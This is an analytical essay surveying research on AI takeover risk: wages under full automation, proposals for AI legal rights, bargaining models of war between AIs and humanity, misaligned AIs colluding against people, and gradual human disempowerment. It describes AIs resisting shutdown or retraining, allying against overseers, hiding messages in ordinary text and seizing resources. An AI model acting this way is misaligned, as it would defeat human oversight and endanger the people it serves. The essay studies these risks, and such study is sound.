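*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that humans may have no comparative advantages worth paying a subsistence wage for. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a less alarming result. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, models an economy in which computers can do any human task with enough computing power, or compute, and the supply of compute keeps growing.

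Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an unlimited rise in its value. Producing energy and feeding people are probably examples. He calls all other work "supplementary", and this might include the arts and hospitality. He proves that AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, though humans may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

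Restrepo explains why this is consistent with comparative advantage, which suggests that AI should specialize and leave the rest to humans. If AI did only part of the bottleneck work, that part would grow with compute, while the part left to humans would stay fixed and hold everything else back. AI therefore has to do both parts. In the example above, once there is enough AI that some of it cleans rooms, the price of a clean room is one design and the human earns exactly 10 designs an hour.

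Restrepo's general formula for the wage of someone who competes with AI is:

wage = A × C

Here C is the compute needed to replicate the person's work, measured on the task that needs the most, and A is the output per unit of compute. People who do supplementary work that AI does not do earn less than this, since otherwise their work would be worth automating.

Labour's share of national income falls towards zero because only compute keeps growing, while the human contribution stays limited. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the economy's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴, so 8 billion people would contribute less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. The resulting ceiling on wages, which Fortune (2026) describes as low, is low compared with the size of the economy, but Restrepo finds that average wages would still be higher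 than before AI could do all the work.

His workers do better than the room cleaner because his model has no fixed supply of land or energy for people and machines to compete over. In *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that his results require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour, and they consider the benefits to workers "much less assured". In an earlier model, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), resources in fixed supply, such as minerals, could lead to stagnation and a collapse in wages. Whether resources are fixed matters more than anything else in the models to whether humans could afford to live alongside AI.

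Other economists think human work could stay valuable for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops the assumption that all kinds of tasks take the same amount of compute to automate. Walking around and handling objects may take far more than mathematics. If these physical tasks take enough compute, humans keep some of the physical bottleneck work and a positive share of income, possibly permanently. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the scarce human contribution is checking what AI produces, because unchecked work can look valuable while doing damage. This could keep people employed, though perhaps not for very long, until machines can check as well as they do.

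Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that wages can rise while the labour share falls. They estimate that the falling share accounted for 16% of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019, and that more automation would raise wages in all twelve industrialized countries they examined. But firms in these economies still need human workers, so the result is weak evidence about an economy in which they don't.

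All these models also assume that whoever controls the AI pays people for their work. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to avoid paying workers what their work is worth. An AI acting on its own goals could take what it wanted without paying anyone.

### Could law keep the trade going?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems legal rights to make trade more beneficial than violence. The proposal concerns AI that is at least as capable as humans, makes long-term plans and has goals that conflict with human ones. Under current law such an AI would be property. Its owner would have a reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI would have a reason to resist.

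They represent the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If humans and the AI leave each other alone, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would be better off at peace.

A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to sue in. Salib and Goldstein also reject simply giving AI a right not to be shut down. That right would burden humans, who would be tempted to withdraw it later, so the AI would have little reason to trust them.

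They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. Each deal would be small enough for an ordinary court to enforce, and would leave both sides better off. In their model, a surprise attack can win 5,000 points but ends the trade, while trading earns each side 3 points per round, which adds up to more than 5,000 after 1,667 rounds.

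The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends on more than having enough rounds. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds are needed. That is wrong if the AI is impatient enough. If it values each round at 99.9% of the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 3,000 points, and attacking is still worth more. Trade is worth more only if the AI values each round at more than 99.94% of the one before. A small chance in each round that humans will attack has much the same effect as impatience.

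Some evidence from human affairs suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases both sides needed roughly the same things to live, and neither could do all of the other's work. The cases therefore don't establish what would happen if one side could do all of the other's work.

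Salib and Goldstein accept that their plan fails if human labour becomes worthless to AI. They think whether that happens depends largely on which resource the AI is short of. An AI that wanted to find prime numbers and was short of chips, which humans don't need to survive, could hire people to maintain its servers. It could pay them in vaccine formulas and have more computing time for primes. If it was short of energy, which humans also need, it would have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

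They hope that a more capable AI would be less likely to run short of energy, because it might develop fusion power. They also argue that trade generally becomes more valuable as AI improves, because the AI's time is worth more. That is true, but the resources that keep humans alive also become more valuable to the AI. If the AI in the table became ten times better at designing, a room cleaner could earn up to 100 designs an hour instead of 10, but an hour's upkeep would be worth 1,000 designs instead of 100. Cleaning would still cover at most a tenth of the human's upkeep.

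The main objection to the proposal is that rights would make a dangerous AI more dangerous. It could earn money legally, spend it on weapons, political influence or self-improvement, and attack once it no longer needed humans. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to an AI too weak to threaten anyone, or to one so strong that it could already win with almost no loss to itself. For an AI in between, they say, rights would at worst delay a conflict that would otherwise happen almost immediately.

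They admit that the delay could be fatal, because people might have been able to beat the AI at the start but have no chance against it later. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI could lose money or be barred from some kinds of business if it improved itself without human oversight or invested in weapons. They also advise against giving AI any right to copy itself freely or to keep its activities private. To further deter an attack by AI, they suggest a system that could cripple advanced chip production in response, which would probably hurt AI more than people.

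Courts could probably enforce such duties while humans were still stronger, but that is when the duties are least needed. The case for accepting the risk depends heavily on the claim that conflict is almost certain without AI rights, which follows in the model from the payoffs Salib and Goldstein chose. If people could contain a moderately powerful AI, or correct its goals before it became dangerous, they would have much less reason to let it grow rich.

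## War or alliance between AI systems

Christiano thought that fighting between AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. But a war would also destroy things the AIs want, such as power stations and data centres, and systems that plan well should foresee this. Political scientists have a standard model of why states fight even though war is destructive, and researchers have since applied it to AI.

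### The bargaining model

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) begins by asking why two sides go to war when they could have agreed to the same outcome beforehand and avoided the losses from fighting.

Suppose A and B both want a resource worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 10. On average, war is worth this much to them:

A: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

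B: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

A and B can together expect 80 from a war, but they have 100 to share if they don't fight. A should accept anything above 50, and B should accept anything above 30, which leaves A with less than 70. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war. This *bargaining range* is as wide as their combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Even two AIs with completely incompatible goals would do better to divide the resource than to fight over it.

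The model assumes that neither side prefers a 50% chance of getting everything to a guarantee of getting half. Fearon thinks this is true of most national leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception. The assumption is less safe for AI systems. An agent whose goal was that no other AI should exist would gain little from controlling half the world's computers, so it might well gamble on getting all of them.

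Fearon also assumes that the sides can divide the resource. He doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because the sides can usually trade something else or draw lots. Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts among families. A lottery that gave A a 60% chance of the whole resource would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, and each would be 10 better off than in a war.

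### How bargaining fails

Suppose B believes that its chance of winning is 0.7, while A still believes that A's chance is 0.6. B now expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war and won't accept less. A won't accept less than 50. Together they demand 110, so no split of the 100 would satisfy both.

When two sides disagree about their relative strength, at least one of them must be wrong. Rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so Fearon traces such disagreements to private information, such as a weapon that only one side knows about. Telling each other how strong they are may not settle the disagreement, because both sides have a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal, and a side that proved its strength by revealing its plans might spoil them. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) conclude in *Causes of War* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the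 sides have different information about the balance of power.

Two sides can also fight even when they agree on all the facts. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 next year, and that only the split they end up with then matters. A will expect 80 from a war next year, so B can expect at most 20 from that split. B can expect 30 by fighting now, so it attacks, although both would prefer a lasting split of 65 for A and 35 for B. A would be willing to promise B the 35, but it would have good reason to break the promise once it was stronger.

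Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*. B attacks because of the bad peace it would otherwise have to accept later, not because it fears that A will attack. A could sometimes prevent the war by giving up part of its future strength, but in this example B could do better by waiting only if A kept its chance of winning below 0.8.

In another version of the model, the resource pays out every year, and A can try to buy peace by letting B have the whole of the first year's payout. B still attacks if:

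δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is what B loses by fighting, as a share of one year's payout, and δ is how much B values next year's payout relative to this year's. If A's chances are 0.6 and 0.9 and c is 0.1, B attacks when δ is above about 0.68. Patience makes war more attractive to B because a patient B cares more about all the years in which it will be weak. Patience had the opposite effect in Salib and Goldstein's model of trade with AI.

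A large advantage from striking first can also rule out a stable peace. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if A attacks by surprise and 0.45 if B does. A then needs at least 65 to be content with peace, and B needs at least 45, which again adds up to 110. Fearon doubts that this has often caused wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had all been living at peace with the same weapons. AI systems may be different, since one might disable another before it could retaliate.

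### Opponents that can read each other

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* is a research agenda by Jesse Clifton on preventing conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. The Center fears that agents might deliberately cause suffering on an enormous scale, and thinks that designing AI systems to be more cooperative is one of the best ways to prevent that. Clifton considers private information and commitment problems the most plausible of Fearon's explanations for war, and asks how they would apply to AI systems.

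Programs can read one another's code, an access people don't have to one another's minds. Game theorists have shown that this could secure peace in a prisoner's dilemma like Salib and Goldstein's. Suppose A and B each submit a program to choose for them, and each program can read the other. A's program keeps the peace if B's is identical to it and otherwise attacks. B can do no better than submit the same program, because any other would bring an attack and leave B worse off than at peace. Both sides then keep the peace out of self-interest alone, without needing a court.

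Openness might also settle disagreements about strength. Clifton gives the example of two countries that trust the same war simulator. They could run it to learn each side's chance of winning, then allocate the disputed territory by a lottery with those odds. The simulator solves the information problem but leaves the commitment problem, because the loser could still attack instead of accepting the result.

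Today's AI models can't easily use the trick with identical programs. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code, and an AI would also have to be sure that its rival was running the code it had shown. Future AI systems might overcome both difficulties, but if humans couldn't follow the code, they would have to trust the AIs' description of it.

An AI might change its own goals to become a better negotiator. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that this could help it make promises and threats and resist blackmail. For example, an AI that made itself value honesty for its own sake could make promises that others would believe, provided they could see at least some of its goals. Miller and his coauthors think this conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis,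 because the AI's intelligence would then influence what it wanted. On this view, an AI's indifference to humans need not be permanent, but it would have a reason to change only for parties that were worth bargaining with and could check that it had changed, and humans might not be among them.

Making every AI faithful to its overseers wouldn't be enough to prevent war. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), systems that try to do what their overseers want could still get into conflicts that the overseers would not endorse. An AI could be very good at engineering but bad at bargaining, or it could misjudge how much its overseers would give up to avoid a fight.

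### Racing to commit

Commitments can start wars as well as prevent them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

The same thing could happen to A and B. Suppose A irrevocably commits itself to attack unless it gets at least 68. If B finds out in time, it will accept 32, because war would be worth only 30 to it. But if B had committed first to attack unless it got 48, A would have accepted 52. Each side therefore wants to commit first. If they commit at the same moment, their demands add up to 116, more than the 100 they have to divide, and they go to war even though both know it is a mistake.

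Clifton considers such *commitment races* a real danger for AI systems and the people who run them. He leaves open whether transparency would help. It might let countries notice a doomsday device before it is finished, but it also gives a driver more reason to throw out the steering wheel, because the other driver can see it happen. An AI could protect itself by making its commitment not apply to any rival that had already committed, but that would give rivals a good reason to commit quickly.

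Clifton also discusses surrogate goals, a way to make threats less harmful. A designer makes an AI care about something worthless, such as a particular metal ball, as much as it cares about the people it is supposed to protect. A blackmailer would then gain just as much by threatening the ball, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. This would work only if blackmailers believed that the AI really cared about the ball. Clifton warns that research on commitment could backfire by making threats more effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which Clifton co-wrote, has since covered dangers from interacting AI systems more broadly.

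### War between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a different conflict, between AI and humanity. He argues that AI systems would be unusually likely to end up at war with humanity if they had roughly human-level power and their goals conflicted with those of humans.

Neither side would know its chances of winning. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how well an AI would fight, there has never been a war of this kind, and biological weapons are useless against software. People might also refuse to believe that AIs were agents they could bargain with. Goldstein thinks people would then in effect put their chance of victory at 1. In the example with A and B, a side that confident would demand at least 90, and the other would accept only if it expected very little from war.

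The balance of power would also keep shifting as AI systems improved, perhaps in sudden jumps. A compromise between humans and AIs could shift it further, because a deal over an off switch, or over how far AIs may improve themselves, would make one side stronger and let it demand more.

Goldstein adds a reason why such a war might be hard to limit. He represents each side's choice between limited and total war like this, with humanity's payoff first:

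| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity fights a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Humanity fights a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides in a war do best if both show restraint, but a side that expects total war does better by fighting one too. Human enemies often settle on conspicuous limits, such as stopping at a coastline or not using nuclear weapons. These limits work partly because both sides have something similar to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians, in which case humans would have nothing comparable to spare in exchange for the safety of their own.

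He suggests measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, trading with AIs, and perhaps giving them their own territory, such as Antarctica. A published list could also match each human city with a computing cluster of equal value, to create the missing symmetry.

Two AIs at war would have fewer of these problems. They might read each other's code, and both would have data centres to protect, so they could agree not to attack them. They would have no similar reason to spare human cities. Shifts in power could be even more dangerous between AIs, because both could be improving fast and either could suddenly pull ahead. People would probably also keep building newer and stronger models, which would put an existing AI in B's position. It might attack its rivals, or the people building them, before it fell behind.

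Goldstein excludes the case in the ant comparison. He says that models of this kind have no application to humans who step on anthills, since conflict costs the stronger side less and less as the gap in power grows. The bargaining range shows the same thing. The most that the weaker side can get is:

(the stronger side's chance of losing × 100) + the stronger side's cost of fighting

With the original numbers, B can get up to 0.4 × 100 + 10 = 50. If an AI were certain to beat humans but would lose 2 by fighting, humans could get at most 2 of the 100. That would be plenty if the resource were the Sun's whole output, of which the Earth receives less than a billionth, but a disaster if it were the world's farmland. If the AI were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, humans would have no bargaining power.

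### Humans caught between two AIs

Fearon's model has only two sides, so it leaves out bystanders who live on the battlefield. The illustration below, which does not come from any of the works above, keeps A and B as two AI systems and adds humans as a third party.

Suppose a war between A and B would do 80 points of harm to humans by wrecking farms and power grids. If A and B give that harm no weight, A still expects 50 points from war and B still expects 30, so the bargaining range is the same as before. If B mistakenly believes that its chance of winning is 0.7, the two sides still fight, losing 20 points between them while humans lose 80.

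If A and B cared about humans, they would count harm to humans as an extra loss from fighting, which would make a deal easier. When B overestimates its chances, A and B demand 110 between them, so these extra losses would have to total at least 10 for any split to work. If they were shared equally, each system would have to count the 80 points of harm to humans as a loss of at least 5 to itself, which means caring about that harm at least a sixteenth as much as about its own losses.

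Christiano thought that if AIs cared very slightly about humans, that might save humans in peacetime. In this example, caring that little would do almost nothing to prevent the war, which supports his suggestion that such AIs might still kill humans while fighting each other.

A deal between two AI systems wouldn't necessarily save humans. If one takes 60% of a resource and the other takes 40%, nothing is left for humans. Whether this matters depends on the resource, since humans could manage without the asteroids but not without the Earth's fresh water.

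### An alliance against humans

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that misaligned AIs would side together against humans even though they would have no loyalty to each other. This contradicts some people's hope of controlling powerful AI systems by playing them off against each other. They hope this would work because the goals of misaligned AIs probably conflict with one another as well as with human goals, so each AI might be willing to report the others to humans.

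Some of its arguments are exotic. Superintelligent systems might reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices and treat its own decision as settling what all of them would do, so they could agree to conspire without exchanging a message. They might also plan to build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mix of their goals, which would let them divide the gains without trusting one another afterwards. Or they could hide messages in ordinary text, where no human would notice them.

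The main argument is that if AIs could negotiate with each other much faster than with humans, they might leave humans out. It compares humans to a tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonize. The nations hate each other, so a clever member of the tribe offers to help one against the other. But the nations' diplomats talk to each other constantly and know each other's history, while the tribe gets only an occasional meeting. The diplomats soon work out what the tribe is doing, and the rival nation makes a better counter-offer. The tribe loses because others settle its future in negotiations that it can't join.

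Hernán Cortés allied with the Tlaxcalans because he needed their thousands of warriors to conquer the Aztec empire. AI systems might likewise value humans as allies for as long as humans controlled factories, armies or electricity. A commenter on the article expects rival coalitions instead of a single alliance of AIs. In this view, AIs that are partly aligned with humans would naturally rally around humanity, and misaligned AIs would form an opposing bloc out of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. This scenario is more hopeful for humans, but it requires some of the AIs to be partly aligned, and it could still end in a world war.

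The bargaining model gives some support to the fear of an alliance. To gang up on humans, A and B would have to agree on how to divide what they took and trust each other to honour the deal. Avoiding a war with each other would require much the same abilities. AIs that can read each other's code and make credible commitments could therefore be less likely to fight each other and more likely to combine against people.

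### Trust between AIs

The usual reply is that trust between AIs would be hard to build. AI systems owned by competing companies would have no obvious way to inspect each other, while each company could inspect its own system freely. An AI that received an email proposing a conspiracy would have to consider that a human overseer might have written it. And any technique that let one AI verify another's goals would probably help humans verify them too, so alignment might also be easier in a world where AIs could easily trust each other.

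This is a good argument about AI systems that people still understand fairly well. It is weaker for superintelligence, since an AI might be able to check another's goals by methods that humans couldn't use or follow. *A Common-Sense Case* assumes that humans have failed to solve alignment, in which case they would have no reliable way to tell whether an AI was helping them verify its goals or deceiving them.

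Another reply is that AIs would not want to weaken property rights. An AI that helped rob humans today might be obsolete in a few years, and newer AIs could then rob it. Human societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people expect to be old one day. But AIs could respect the property rights of machines and not those of humans. The distinction between machines and humans is as conspicuous as the coastlines that help limit wars, and an AI could support robbing humans without fear of becoming one.

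Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can prevent AI systems from colluding. Instead of relying on a few all-purpose agents with long memories and lasting goals, people could have one system propose a plan and several others look for flaws in it. The systems would find it hard to agree on a lie if they differed in their training, knowledge and roles, and couldn't communicate freely. A conspiracy could also fail if even one system able to expose it stayed honest.

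Drexler's case is convincing for systems that people deliberately keep separate. But companies may not want to keep them separate, because an agent is more useful if it remembers its work and communicates with other agents. Agents from the same company can act together without permission, as OpenAI's did against Hugging Face in July 2026, but this is only weak evidence about how agents from rival companies would behave.

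Goldstein also recommends giving AI systems a wide range of designs to make it harder for them to coordinate against humans. But he also says that minds that analyse information differently are more likely to disagree about who would win a war. Varying the designs to prevent an alliance might therefore make war between AI systems more likely. Drexler's proposal avoids much of this problem by giving most systems narrow tasks and little power of their own.

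### Who would decide to go to war

Human governments currently decide whether to go to war, whereas all of this assumes that AI systems would decide. The World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* quotes Zachary Burdette and co-authors, who think that people overstate the risk of AI setting off new wars because "decisions to start wars are fundamentally about politics, not technology". The Foundation's Alex de Waal answers that any risk above zero is cause for alarm, but this is a poor answer because almost every risk is above zero.

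In the bargaining model, a government could be in B's position if it expected a rival's AI to give that rival a decisive military advantage next year. The decision to attack would be political, but its leaders would make it because of the technology. AI could also influence such decisions by giving leaders bad advice, a possibility that researchers have begun to test in simulated crises.

Burdette and his co-authors are still right that a government can refuse to fight, whatever its AI recommends. That is a strong reason to doubt that AI systems will start wars while people command the armies and can overrule the software. It does not apply to AI systems that have escaped human control, or to governments that have handed the decision to AI because people react too slowly.

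## Humans sidelined without a war

A government that lets AI decide on war because people react too slowly gives up that decision voluntarily. Companies and households might give up many more decisions for similar reasons, and humans could then end up disempowered even if no AI ever attacked them or another AI. One account of how this might happen is a story about companies that automate until people have no part in them. Another is about whole societies, and its claim is that institutions serve people partly because they need them.

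### The production web

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several versions of a story in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is to blame. The first version goes like this:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Tech companies use it to build software that studies a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work.
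2. Firms that automate slowly fall behind, so almost every industry adopts the software. Some firms even replace their chief executives.
3. The most automated firms negotiate and deliver faster, and they trade more and more with one another. Between them they cover materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, so they no longer need anything from other companies. Critch calls them a "production web".
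4. One of the firms builds software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the human workers have left with generous retirement packages.
5. Banks run by humans are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. This makes it hard to take the firms to court, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers.
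6. People eventually realize that the firms are pursuing goals that conflict with human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and people rely on them for basic needs.
7. The firms use up or ruin things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Until the sixth step, most people gain from most of the decisions. Firms make more money, customers pay less, and workers retire early, so each step can be worth taking even if nobody wants the final outcome.

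Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead at different times and someone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. Likewise, stopping one company or fixing one AI system might do little if competition still pushed the others to automate.

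In a fast version of this scenario, automated trading organizations become dominant in about a year. They build 100,000 free houses a day and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from asking for regulation. Three of the organizations then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. When one gets ahead, the three AI systems avoid a conflict by agreeing to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, which leaves nothing for humans.

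### Where would the profits go?

Christiano disagreed with Critch in the comments under the story. He argued that if every AI in the production web faithfully served its firm's shareholders, the firms would still automate, trade with one another and invest as efficiently as they could. But they would eventually spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, which would surely include air and water. If they didn't, Christiano thought, some of the AIs must have stopped serving their owners, and the story would be about ordinary misalignment.

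Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first, a company's board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but a board that stopped alone would fall behind. Although the AI obeys at every step, the company drifts away from what its board wants.

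Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1 (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). This calculation overstates how much small errors accumulate, because people usually correct mistakes before a million of them pile up. It is more realistic for boards that have stopped checking for mistakes.

Christiano also doubted that ruthless firms would gain on the others very quickly. Suppose that owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, while a human owner reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the human's share of it will have been multiplied by:

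10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

The human has lost about a third of their share (Christiano's rough figure was a half), but is almost 7,000 times richer. Supporting human life therefore puts a firm at very little competitive disadvantage, as long as nobody takes its property by force.

However, land and fresh water won't grow 10,000-fold. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which machines make most things cheaply but land, energy connections and the like stay scarce. A person's wealth in the model is:

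wealth = m + pE

Here m is the person's money, E is how much of the scarce asset they own, and p is its price. Suppose the asset is land and its price rises from 1 to 10. The wealth of someone with 100 in money and 50 units of land rises from 150 to 600. Someone with 150 in money and no land still has 150, but it now buys 15 units instead of 150. In the model, the price rises only if automation reduces what people spend on machine-made goods, which leaves them more money to bid for land. If it rises, people without land could lose their place to live while the average human owner gets richer.

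Another commenter thought governments would step in, because the United States and China regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and few enough countries and companies matter that they could reach a deal. The commenter also expected that even roughly honest AI advisers would tell leaders that everyone, including the leaders, was going to die. Critch was less confident. In 2021 he guessed that there was a 10% or greater chance that competing cultures would race each other to extinction this century, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI.

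Governments would also need time to react. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that mix humans and machines reduce their human share continuously as AI improves. But if an industry has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, a small improvement in AI can wipe out the human-only firms all at once. Critch's production web moves towards that kind of split, so the change it describes might speed up quite suddenly after a slow start.

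### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry from firms to states and culture. They argue that AI could end human influence by improving in small steps, without a coordinated attempt to seize power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run. If machines become more competitive than people at work, decision-making, art and even companionship, that reason disappears. People would then have to rely on laws, property and the goodwill of whoever was in charge.

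Firms pay people because they need workers, and people influence what firms produce by spending their wages. When a machine replaces a worker, the worker loses both the wage and that influence.

States need people to pay taxes, fight and staff offices. A government therefore has a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and citizens can pressure it by refusing to cooperate.

Cultural beliefs and customs used to spread only through humans, so those that killed their followers or left them unable to work tended to disappear. AI systems could keep producing and spreading ideas that harm people, and the harm would not slow an automated economy.

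In a country where taxes on data centres provided almost all of the government's income and machines did the work of the army, a general strike would cost the treasury almost nothing, and there would be no soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. Schools and hospitals would no longer pay for themselves by making workers more productive. Ministers might keep them open out of decency or to win elections, but they would lose the financial reason, which had applied even to ministers who weren't decent.

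The three effects could then reinforce each other. The AI companies would pay most of the taxes, so ministers would listen when they asked for cheap land or fewer limits on replacing workers. More people would lose their wages and, with them, their influence over what the media produced. AI-made media might persuade people that human decisions were inefficient or a security risk, an attitude that Kulveit and colleagues think could spread. Voters who believed this would let the state automate more.

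*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it claims that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted elections. The only source it cites for this dates from 2014, so it offers little evidence about elections since then. The example of the imagined country shows that the spiral could just as well start with the budget.

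Oil states provide better evidence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares automated economies to "rentier states" such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which live mainly on income from natural resources. The Saudi and Omani governments spend a lot on their citizens, so the paper is wrong to include them when it says that most people in these states live in abject poverty. Saudis and Omanis live fairly comfortably but have little say in how their monarchs govern them, which is closer to disempowerment. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but its voters were firmly in charge before anyone found it, and they still are. A state that doesn't need its people's taxes can therefore ignore its people, but strong institutions may stop it from doing so.

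The paper recommends taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to care about citizens. The tax would fall on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The money could support people who had lost their wages. But the government would then depend on AI for its income, much as oil states depend on oil, so the country would still need a way to make ministers spend the money on the public.

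### Owners, voters and honest advisers

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people would stop earning wages but argues that they would still own the companies and machines. The profits would go to them, and they could have AI systems invest the money. Even if AIs earned wages, competition could push their pay down to roughly what it costs to run them, because it is easy to make more AIs. Governments could also tax whatever AIs earned above that. Since humans would have the money, they would also decide which films and ideas sold.

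Davidson finds it hard to see how the most powerful people would lose power. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment is solved, each of them can ask a truthful superintelligence whether their current policy will end in disaster, and there are few enough of them to agree on a change. He therefore expects power to end up with a small number of humans. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either a small group holding power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

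This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it is much less reassuring for people who neither own shares nor run a government. Their interests could stop mattering whether machines or a few dozen humans made the decisions.

But most people can vote. Another critic of the paper asked why a politician couldn't win by pointing out that "everyone is starving while we build gold statues" to AI gods. In a working democracy, that campaign would probably be popular. But it would have to happen while officials and police, or the machines that had replaced them, still carried out voters' decisions.

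Kulveit replied to Davidson in the comments that property rights exist because a state enforces them, and that only a state can tax AI companies. Both safeguards would therefore make people rely more on the state just as it needs them less. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but the state currently depends on people too, for taxes and soldiers, and Kulveit worries about what will happen when it no longer does.

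Even with secure property, wealth may protect people's comfort better than their influence. In Christiano's example, the owner who lives on part of the income becomes thousands of times richer, but their share of the economy still falls by about a third. That smaller share can support a very comfortable life, but it would buy less influence, and Davidson is relying on human wealth for both.

Kulveit also doubts that humans' formal power would remain real. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago the king had a large say in what it collected and could spend the money, but today's king has almost no such power. Humans might likewise own a fortune on paper while AI systems decided what to do with it.

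A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne after trying something similar. Later kings gave up their remaining power partly because they knew what might happen if they refused. The history therefore looks more like an AI takeover by force, followed by the surrender of other countries, than a gradual loss of control.

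The same commenter thought a different part of the story fitted better. Many of the best writers were commoners, aristocrats read them, and some aristocrats came to agree that the people should have more power. AI writers could persuade humans to give up power in the same way. But the French court put up with Voltaire because nobody on its own side was as witty. AI would make witty writing cheap, so people who wanted humans to stay in charge could probably produce equally entertaining material with only 1% of the money.

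Kulveit's main objection on culture is that Davidson treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. His example is Elon Musk. He thinks anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan have influenced Musk's opinions, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who write them. Davidson replied that humans would own the AIs that produced culture, and that ideas which did Musk serious harm would also reduce his influence. Kulveit's example is based on an impression rather than a measurement. But companies have long spent money on changing what customers want, so it would be odd if AI couldn't change people's preferences too.

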